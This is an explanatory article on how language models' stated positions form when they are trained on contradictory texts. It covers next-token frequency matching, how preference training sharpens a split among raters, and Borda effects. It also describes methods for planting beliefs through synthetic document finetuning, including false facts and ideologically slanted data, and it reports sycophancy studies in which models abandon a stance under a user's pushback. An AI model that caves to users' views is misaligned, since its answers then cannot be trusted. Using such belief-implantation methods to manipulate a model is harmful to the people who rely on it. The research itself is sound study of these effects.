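# Conflicting-stance evaluations: how consistently language models hold positions after training on contradictory views

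## What it means to train a model on opposing positions

A conflicting-stance evaluation tests how disagreement in a language model's training data affects its answers. Researchers train the model on texts that argue opposite sides of a question, then ask it the question in many ways and check which side its answers take and whether they are consistent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of human writing, which contain opposing views on most debatable questions. The evaluation reproduces this situation on a small scale, where researchers know how much of the text argues each side.

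Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 articles about a proposed congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter a city centre at busy hours. Of these, 700 argue for the charge and 300 argue against it. She trains a model on all of them and then asks it what it thinks of the charge.

The proposition is the statement in dispute, here "the city should introduce a congestion charge". The stance of a text or answer is whether it supports the proposition, opposes it or is neutral. The 1,000 articles, 700 favourable and 300 hostile, form a stance-conflict dataset with a mixing ratio of 70 to 30. For comparison, the researcher also needs a one-sided arm, which is a second copy of the model trained only on the favourable articles or only on the hostile ones.

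Consistency means agreement among a model's answers to questions that should receive the same answer. "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" and "Would a congestion charge be a good policy for the city?" are close enough that answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other looks like a contradiction. Consistency is different from correctness, and Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured them separately in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, which tested factual knowledge in the models of that time. A dummy baseline that always gave the most common answer to a given type of question was perfectly consistent and correct about 23 percent of the time.

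### Where the articles enter training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this at billions or trillions of examples and calls the resulting model a base model. A base model mostly just continues text. It might respond to a question about the congestion charge with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out.

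Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-word training on a smaller collection of dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. In preference training, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they picked. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

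The 1,000 articles could go in at any of these stages. Pretraining a large model costs more than most research groups can pay, so they usually take a finished model and train it further. That model has already processed a good deal of writing about road pricing and may lean one way before the researcher begins. *MillStone* (2025) tested a set of models on debated issues without supplying arguments for either side, repeating each of six neutral prompts 15 times. All the models that went through the full set of issues leaned towards "pro", and for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the "pro" share reached 78.8 percent. If the congestion-charge model would have said "for" anyway, that answer after training reveals little about the effect of the 700 articles, so the researcher has to ask the question before training as well as after.

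Preference training causes a different difficulty. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) observed that many assistants answer direct questions about controversial issues with some version of "as an AI, I don't hold personal opinions". That reply may hide whatever effect the articles had. Ordinary training also does not require a model's answers to agree with each other. Elazar and colleagues made this point about the models of 2021. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and still found surprisingly few methods that increase consistency.

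### What the model might do with both sides

Suppose the researcher asks her question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Five things could happen.

- The model matches frequencies. About 70 answers come out for the charge and 30 against, as in the articles, and the model prefers neither side.
- The model adopts one side. All or nearly all the answers are "for", and the 300 hostile articles leave no visible trace. One would expect the majority side to win, though nothing guarantees it.
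- The model separates the positions by context. It keeps both and chooses by a cue such as source, persona or language. If most of the hostile articles came from motoring magazines, a prompt that mentions such a magazine brings out "against".
- The model takes a hedged middle position: there are good arguments on both sides, and it depends on the city.
- The answers follow no pattern. They change with small differences in wording, and neither the mixing ratio nor any cue predicts them.

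*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that some stances reversed when the prompt language changed, which looks like context separation. The paper suggests this may happen because Turkish-language documents more often support the Turkish position on the disputed Aegean islands, and Greek-language documents the Greek one. This is a conjecture about the training data, though it fits the pattern.

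A single answer of "for" fits every outcome on the list except the hedge. Even 70 "for" answers out of 100 could come from either frequency matching or context separation, if 30 of the prompts contain the hostile cue. The count also depends on how the software chooses words. A model that gives "for" a probability of 70 percent will split its answers if the software samples words in proportion to their probability. If the software always chooses the most likely word, the same model outputs "for" all 100 times, which makes frequency matching look the same as adopting a side.

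A model that reproduces its training data most faithfully, by matching the frequency of each position, also scores badly on consistency. With a 70/30 split, two of its answers picked at random agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always takes the majority position gets a perfect score, even though it has in effect discarded the other 300 articles.

### Conflict in training, in the prompt and in conversation

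Contradictions arise at several points in a model's training and use, and the research literature often discusses them together. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), the broadest survey, covers conflicts among texts on the web, among the labels that human annotators assign, and in the use of a finished model. It places the first two mainly in the training data. Preference training depends on annotators who compare answers, and these annotators disagree. Work cited in the survey traces the disagreement partly to who the annotators are and how the task is phrased. A model can therefore pick up a dispute over a congestion charge from articles and again from the people who grade its answers.

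*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. Intra-memory conflict is between things the model learned in training, inter-context conflict is between documents in the prompt, and context-memory conflict is between the prompt and what the model learned. A conflicting-stance evaluation is about intra-memory conflict.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested this with facts instead of opinions. They generated short biographies of 2,000 invented people, and for 1,000 of them added a second biography that differed in a single detail, such as the university the person attended. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and another copy on the same people without the contradicting biographies, then had each complete sentences about where a person studied. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, both copies'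 predictions narrowed together through the middle layers. In the last few layers, the predictions of the copy trained on contradictions became less certain again, while the other copy's continued to converge on one answer. The other three small models showed the same pattern. Since nothing in the prompts hinted at a conflict, both versions of the fact had evidently left a trace in the model during training.

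Putting two contradictory documents into a prompt is a different test from training on them, because the model has both texts available when it answers. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting factual answers in texts of about 1,000 words. The models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had told them to reply with only a name, which encourages this, but they still left most contradictions unmentioned without that instruction. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' stances on opinion claims shifted when the prompt included supporting or refuting arguments. If someone pastes an article against congestion charges into the prompt and the model then answers "against", the 1,000 training articles may have had little effect on its answer.

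A user's pushback can also influence the stance a model expresses. SYCON Bench, which *FIGS* (2026) describes, includes a debate setting that gives the model a stance and has the user repeat the same sentence of disagreement for five rounds. A second language model, called a judge model, labels whether each reply still holds the stance. Changing sides under these conditions is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Nogueira and colleagues ran five-turn conversations with 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. When the simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion, the median rate of sycophancy was 50 percent. When the user argued a side and never asked for an opinion, it rose to 79 percent. A researcher studying the effect of the congestion-charge articles therefore has to keep her own views out of the conversation, or she will partly measure the effect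 of those views.

### Why opinions differ from facts

Liu and Roth separate factual conflicts from conflicts in opinion. Factual conflicts are common. In one study they cite, Google returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. But many of these conflicts can be resolved on inspection. Two sources may describe different people called George Washington, or one may be out of date about who runs a company. Sometimes a source is wrong. In each case there is a correct answer, and the researcher can score the model against it.

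The articles on the congestion charge also contain factual claims, such as whether traffic fell in other cities, but the proposition is about what the city should do. People who agree on every traffic figure can still disagree about that because they weigh drivers' costs against cleaner air differently. No answer key shows which side the model should have learned. The 70/30 split doesn't show this either, because it only reflects which articles the researcher collected, and she could as easily have collected 500 on each side.

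Calling any of the five outcomes a mistake therefore requires a further argument. Liu and Roth argue that opinion-based disagreement should lead a model to give balanced answers with several perspectives, whereas a factual contradiction should lead it to reason over the evidence. This is a reasonable recommendation for designers, but it does not predict what training will produce. There is also a case for preserving the split, since the survey reports that models trained on the full spread of annotators' labels consistently do better than models trained on a single aggregated label. But that result comes from labelling tasks, and it is not clear that a chatbot serves its users by opposing the charge in three conversations out of ten.

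Models may also learn differently from conflicting opinions than from conflicting facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers to factual questions tend to prefer the correct one. The effect was modest in the small models tested. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) preferred the correct answer 59 percent of the time when the errors were random, and models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance on the main dataset. Unlike random errors, the 300 articles against the congestion charge make arguments that support each other, so results on conflicting facts are an uncertain guide to conflicting opinions.

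Evaluators can measure a model's consistency even when they can't measure its correctness. For example, they can check whether its answers about the charge agree with each other without deciding whether the charge is a good idea.

### What a stated position is evidence of

If the model answers "I support the charge", this shows at least that this wording produced this answer once. That the model believes anything is a much larger claim, and philosophers disagree about it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the simplest argument in favour: models seem to know things such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It also holds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, which makes support for the congestion charge a harder case than knowing that Paris is the capital. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for counting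 an internal state as a belief, and leaves open whether any state in a model meets them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that current experimental techniques may not measure these degrees of confidence correctly, even if models have them.

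Phrasing an answer in the first person adds very little evidence that the model holds the position. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that nobody in post-training checks the model's internal states, because nobody has access to them. Annotators can judge only the text, and the model may say "I support" because they liked that kind of phrase.

Experiments can answer the more modest question of whether one stated position helps predict a model's other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this for uncertain facts. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single number per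 case, which they read as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance.

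Each of those questions has a correct answer, since a patient either has kidney disease or does not. The result may therefore not apply to a stance on road pricing, but the method could. If answering "for" also predicts how the model ranks transport policies or which draft letter to the council it rates higher, the stated stance is evidence of a broader pattern in the model's responses. If it predicts nothing else, there is little reason to call it a position. Smolin and Wilder take no side on whether such a pattern is a belief, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that it is.

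They also found that a model which reasons in text before answering can reach different probabilities in different runs of the same case. In the two models they examined, differences in the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation. One run of the congestion-charge question is therefore weak evidence even of how the same model will answer on the next run.

### No single standard test

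Conflicting-stance evaluation has no established benchmark. Novikova and colleagues found that even the wider literature on consistency has no agreed definition of the term and no standard way to assess it. Researchers use narrow definitions that sometimes contradict each other. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) described a similar problem in research on models' opinions. They warned in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* that different evaluation methods may yield different results and that it is unclear how the studies relate to one another. Results depend heavily on how the researcher elicits the stance, whether by a forced choice, a rating scale or an open question.

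The evidence comes from several lines of work that developed separately. Some researchers train models on contradictory facts, as Pham and colleagues did. Others fine-tune models on politically slanted text, or implant a chosen claim through synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on model-written documents that treat the claim as true. Others give trained models the opinion surveys that pollsters give to people. Studies of contradictory facts can control the mixture of training data exactly, but they do not deal with opinions. Researchers who survey models' opinions can seldom see what the models were trained on.

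## What training objectives predict when texts disagree

If the researcher trains her model on the 1,000 congestion-charge articles by next-token prediction, the training objective predicts frequency matching, so about 70 percent of the model's answers should support the charge. If she instead uses preference training, and 70 percent of human raters prefer the favourable answer, the model should give that answer almost every time. Both predictions follow from short calculations, but they rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

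### Why next-token training matches frequencies

At each step of next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for that step is −ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm and q is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.01 when q is 0.99 and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, known as the cross-entropy.

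Suppose each article ends in a one-word verdict, "for" or "against", and nothing earlier in the article gives the verdict away. Let q be the probability the model gives to "for". The 700 favourable articles cost −ln q each and the 300 hostile ones cost −ln(1 − q) each, so the average loss on the verdict is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that gives each verdict a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives "for" a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum, because its loss on each of the 300 hostile articles is 4.6.

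The same holds for any mixture and any number of contexts. Write s for the stance, c for the context (everything that comes before the verdict), p for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out the identity that explains why: cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. The entropy is the uncertainty in the data itself, which no model can reduce. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. In context c it is the sum, over the possible stances, of p(s|c) ln[p(s|c)/q(s|c)]. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when

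q(s|c) = p(s|c)

for every context that occurs in the training texts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies this argument to both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the prediction is the same whichever of these two stages the articles go into.

Real articles express their stance over hundreds of words rather than in a one-word verdict, and a model can express support in many ways. The prediction for opinions therefore assumes that a model that matches its training text token by token also matches it in meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers some support for this assumption. It found that base models are remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, although training scores them only on tokens. A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The tests measured accuracy on questions with correct answers,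 so they support a prediction about stances only indirectly.

Long answers may stray further from the training data than short ones. In training, the model continues text from the training set, but in use it continues its own output, so errors build up. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) identifies this build-up as the main problem. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding* states that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy gives little control over long outputs. A one-word answer therefore tests frequency matching more directly than a 500-word essay.

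### How sampling changes the split

A setting called temperature determines how closely a model's answers follow the learned 70/30 split. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two independent answers agree 58 percent of the time, as calculated earlier.

At temperature 0.5 the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49 and 0.09. After rescaling, "for" has a probability of 0.49/0.58, or about 84 percent, and two answers agree about 74 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, support approaches 100 percent. Three researchers could test the same model at temperatures of 1, 0.5 and near zero and report 70, 84 and 100 percent support. They can avoid this by reading the model's probabilities directly, where the software allows it.

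The arithmetic is exact only for one-token answers, because in longer answers the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that this can change which whole answer is most likely, whereas rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would preserve their order.

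### Why learning the source lowers the loss

Now suppose 500 of the articles come from outlet A, which supports the charge in 90 percent of them, and 500 from outlet B, which supports it in 50 percent. That makes 700 favourable articles (450 from A and 250 from B), so the overall mixing ratio is still 70 to 30. A model that ignores the outlet does best with q = 0.7 for every article, which gives a loss of 0.61. A model that uses the outlet's name can assign "for" a probability of 90 percent after A and 50 percent after B. Its loss is 0.33 on A's articles and 0.69 on B's, an average of 0.51.

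Learning the source lowers the loss by 0.10 per article, so the same objective that predicts frequency matching also predicts that the model will separate contexts when a cue goes along with a stance, and match the frequencies within each one. A later section covers the evidence on how far trained models do this.

When the question names no outlet, the prediction depends on which outlet the prompt resembles. If the prompt is equally likely to come from A or B, the model should say "for" 70 percent of the time. If the wording makes A four times as likely as B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. Two paraphrases of the same question can therefore get different levels of support, even from a model that has learned its training data perfectly.

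A question typed into a chat window may not resemble either outlet's articles. The formula q(s|c) = p(s|c) applies only to contexts that occur in the training texts. If no article contains a user asking an assistant for its opinion, the formula can't be used to predict the model's answer, and the researcher is testing how the model generalises.

### How preference training turns 70 percent into nearly 100

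Suppose that developers show raters two answers to the question about the charge, one supporting it and one opposing it, and 70 percent prefer the supporting answer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a rater prefers answer y to answer y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

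Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the scores gives 70 percent. The minority's 30 percent share can still be calculated from that gap.

The developers then train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π stands for the chatbot's probabilities for its answers, and π_ref for those of the reference model, usually the same chatbot before preference training. The KL divergence between them penalises the chatbot for drifting away from where it started, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). With two answers this becomes

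odds of "for" after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β),

where the odds are the probability of "for" divided by the probability of "against". With β = 1, the multiplier is 7/3. With β = 0.1, it is 7/3 to the tenth power, about 4,800. If the chatbot started at even odds, it now answers "for" 99.98 percent of the time.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Starting at 50% "for" | Starting at 70% "for" | Starting at 1% "for" |
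|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.99% | 98% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bottom row is the realistic one. In their example, if 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the optimal chatbot gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

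The chatbot's answers become nearly unanimous because the two training steps use the reward gap differently. The gap is fitted to how raters divide in the first step, but the second step treats it as a measure of how much better one answer is, so every "against" earns 0.85 less reward even though three raters in ten wanted it. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty for drifting, a 51 to 49 split among raters is enough to make the chatbot give the majority's answer every time.

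When the starting odds are even, β works like a temperature, and β = 0.5 gives the same 84 percent as sampling at temperature 0.5. But preference training changes the model's parameters, and users can't easily undo its effect by raising the temperature afterwards. When Slocum and colleagues tried a temperature of 1.4 on a DPO-trained model, its short stories became more varied but also contained many strings that were not words.

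Xiao and colleagues focus more on the reference model. The chatbot reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. They consider equal probabilities practically impossible. In their tests on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, small models from 2022 and 2023, the reference model often gave one of two sampled answers nearly all the probability. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities. When the reference model favors one answer this strongly, the chatbot may keep favoring it regardless of what the raters prefer.

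Developers sometimes want sharpening. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate among raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and note that researchers attribute much of it to random error. If 30 percent of raters misread the answers, a chatbot improves by following the other 70 percent. But comparison labels look the same whether raters make mistakes or hold different values, and they don't record how strongly raters feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views.

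### Borda count: what happens with a third answer

A chatbot can also hedge, and with three possible answers the majority's favourite may lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when preferences depend on hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other answers.

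The proof uses the fact that, for each answer, the best-fitting rewards predict an average win rate equal to the one in the data. Otherwise, a small change in that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

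*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people ranking three colours. The same rankings also fit the congestion charge. Three raters rank "for" first, the hedge second and "against" last. The other two rank the hedge first, "against" second and "for" last. "For" beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, so it gets six votes out of ten. The hedge gets two votes over "for" and all five over "against", which makes seven out of ten. "Against" gets two.

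The hedge therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer "for" to either alternative. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives the hedge a reward about 0.31 higher than "for". With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot hedges about 95 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda favours broad acceptability over depth of support, and so ranks polarising answers lower. This could be one reason assistants often decline to take sides, though developers may also deliberately train them to decline.

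The outcome also depends on which answers are in the comparison pool. If the first group grows to 70 percent of raters, "for" wins with a Borda count of 0.70, while the hedge has 0.65. Adding a second wording of "against" to the pool leaves the count of "for" at 0.70 but raises the hedge's to 0.77, because the hedge always beats the new answer too. The hedge then wins, even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates are common because the candidate answers come from a language model that produces many versions of the same point.

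Developers often clean the data before training by reducing the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority verdict, which can also reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. "For" wins both of its contests among the original five raters, so it comes first.

Training on users' feedback loses information about how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which helps most users a little but greatly harms poorer students.

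### Work on training with conflicting preferences

The same paper includes an experiment that resembles a conflicting-stance evaluation. In HH-RLHF, half of the comparisons come from raters who chose the more helpful answer and half from raters who chose the less harmful one. These criteria conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52 percent of the prompts, the model trained only on harmlessness did so for 4 percent, and the model trained on both did so for 25 percent.

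They also trained a variant that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in scores the text explains. For one version of the method, the share was 89 percent on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the two combined. The conflict was thus visible in the trained model even though its training data did not identify which criterion each rater used. These 2023 results concern competing instructions to raters and may not carry over to raters who disagree about politics.

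Researchers disagree about how often Borda overrides the majority in practice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that training can violate majority preferences even when every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), however, cites a 2025 result that preference training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The two results rest on different assumptions about the labels, so a researcher needs to know how many people judged each pair before applying either.

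Researchers have proposed several remedies with different aims. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the ideal chatbot reproduces the raters' 70/30 split. In their experiment with Llama-2-7B, this reduced the KL divergence between the chatbot and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match. Slocum and colleagues use separate weights for variety and for closeness to the reference model. One setting gives proportional representation in theory, but they got their best results from settings between that one and standard training.

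Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the chatbot to follow majorities where they exist. They propose maximal lotteries, in which the chatbot uses a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the five raters above, this means answering "for" every time. The chatbot mixes its answers only when majorities form a cycle, with answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A maximal lottery prevents the hedge from overtaking the majority's favourite, but it discards the minority's view as thoroughly as standard training does. Halpern and colleagues describe an approach that keeps the minority's view by fitting several reward models whose combined choices match the raters' split. The developer can then sample from the chatbots trained with these reward models.

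No technical argument settles which of these outcomes is right. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training losses implement different voting rules, and treats the choice among them as a normative decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting raters' judgements into dimensions and handling each in its own way, but acknowledges that this does not settle how to resolve conflicts between values.

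### Where the calculations break down

The derivations describe the minimum of a loss, or the maximum of a reward, for a model that can represent any set of probabilities and has unlimited data. The researcher has only 1,000 articles. If ten of them come from a particular magazine, chance alone can easily shift the share of favourable ones by 14 percentage points. More fundamentally, every headline is also a context, and most headlines occur once, with one verdict, so the training loss is lowest when the model memorises each article's verdict. After many passes through the data, it may have memorised 1,000 separate verdicts without acquiring a general 70/30 lean. Preference data are even sparser, since raters see only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot could give.

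Prior knowledge matters because training usually stops before reaching the minimum. A model that starts at 79 percent "for", close to the "pro" share *MillStone* reported for Llama 3.1 8B, may finish a short run on the articles anywhere between 79 and 70 percent. In preference training, the starting point affects the result even at the optimum, as the last column of the table shows.

A model's capacity limits how well it can separate what different sources say. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives calibration from the cross-entropy objective only for models flexible enough to rescale their own probabilities. Models also use the same parameters in many contexts, so training that raises support for the charge after outlet A's name may also raise it after outlet B's. Reward models have the same limitation. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a reward model restricted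 to a fixed set of features can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, a result Halpern and colleagues review.

The formulas also don't account for the order of the texts. Consider a toy model with a single adjustable number, which starts at 50 percent "for" and changes slightly after each article (a learning rate of 0.1). If the articles arrive in random order, the number hovers around 70 percent. If all 700 favourable articles come first, it rises to about 98 percent, and the 300 hostile ones then lower it to about 4 percent. A real model has billions of parameters and need not forget so completely, but the example shows why researchers shuffle their training texts.

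The order of the training stages affects the predicted answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, but according to the paper, later training may make models less well calibrated because it no longer uses the cross-entropy objective alone. If a researcher trains a finished assistant on her articles, she reverses the usual order, and the final next-token training moves the answers back towards 70/30. If she then adds preference training with raters who split the same way, the calculation again predicts more than 99 percent "for".

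## How stance-conflict datasets are built

To test these predictions, the researcher needs articles that differ in stance and in as little else as possible. If the 700 favourable articles are also longer and better written than the 300 hostile ones, she can't tell whether the model followed the majority or the better prose. No standard method covers the whole process, but researchers have worked out most of the steps for other purposes, such as planting false facts in models or shifting their political views, and she can combine them.

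### Choosing the propositions

Each proposition should make a single claim. "The city should introduce a congestion charge and spend the money on buses" makes two, and a model could support one and oppose the other. Each side also needs several independent arguments, or its articles will soon become repetitive.

Before writing any articles, the researcher asks the model about each candidate topic and records which way it leans. Evidence from factual claims suggests that this starting point matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept 24 false facts of varying plausibility. The probability a model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60 percent of the variation in most measures of how fully the model adopted the false fact. If opinions behave similarly, articles opposing road pricing will have less effect on a model that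 already favours it. The researcher could set the dispute in an invented city that no pretraining text discusses, but the model's general view of congestion charges would still influence its answers.

A result on one proposition, such as road pricing, might be peculiar to that topic, so the researcher needs perhaps 40 propositions. Opinion surveys and debating topics are good sources. *Echoes of Agreement* used an IBM collection of 30,497 arguments that crowd workers wrote on 71 debatable propositions, about 430 per proposition, with labels for stance and quality. To make a dataset from these arguments, the researcher still has to balance the two sides and turn the arguments into articles.

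### Writing articles for each side

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) offers a way to produce thousands of varied articles from one brief. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. They summarise it as a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model then works through four steps:

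1. It lists types of document that might mention the fact.
2. It expands each type into ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes several full documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each document.

For the congestion charge, the researcher writes two briefs, one for the charge and one against it. Both describe the same city, traffic figures and proposed fee of £8 a day. Key arguments replace the key facts. One argument for the charge is that fewer cars would make buses faster, and one against it is that the fee would fall hardest on people who work at night, when few buses run. The document types might include a letter to a newspaper, a submission to the council and a podcast transcript. One idea for a letter is a hospital nurse describing her journey to work. The language model writes the nurse's letter twice, once from each brief, so that both sides have the same number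 of nurses and letters.

The model should have the brief, or universe context, at every step. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision substantially strengthened belief in the claim, then found a bug and published a correction in June 2025. The model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision repaired them. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked best when they agreed with the universe context and stated its content directly, while realism mattered much less. One round of revision helped, but a second made no difference or slightly weakened the effect.

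These findings concern factual beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test normative ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to opinions by training models on synthetic documents that discussed a written specification of how the model should behave. After identical alignment training, models given different specifications could end up with different values. This shows that synthetic documents can shape more than factual recall, although a specification of an assistant's conduct is still quite different from an argument about road pricing.

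Researchers could instead write questions and give each one two opposing answers. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset like this, called IdeoINST. It contains about 6,000 instructions that ask for an opinion, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. The instructions cover six topics in American politics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science.

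The researchers began with 37 to 165 questions per topic from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American pollster. In each round, they showed GPT-4 five instructions drawn at random from the collection and asked for 20 new ones. They discarded any new instruction that scored above 0.6 against an existing one on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Once a topic had at least 1,000 instructions, they had GPT-4 write both responses to each. They told it to avoid overt political labels, so a response could include arguments for a border wall but not describe them as conservative.

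In this format, the congestion charge becomes a question such as "What do you think of charging drivers to enter the city centre?" with one answer on each side. Training on such pairs teaches the model how to answer a user, whereas training on articles tests whether text about an issue changes the model's answers without examples of an assistant answering. The latter is closer to pretraining, so articles suit the researcher's purpose better. She can also borrow from DEBATunE, which has language models debate each other to produce arguments for both sides.

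### Why a disclaimer does not reverse an article

Experiments with factual claims suggest that the researcher can't create the opposing side by taking 300 favourable articles and adding a note to each one saying that its arguments are wrong and the city should reject the charge. This method would take less work and keep length and style identical on both sides, but training on the annotated articles would probably push the model towards supporting the charge.

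Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call this effect Negation Neglect. They invented six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that treated each claim as true. They then added several sentences to the start and end of every document, warning that the story was false. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba, and asked it 50 questions.

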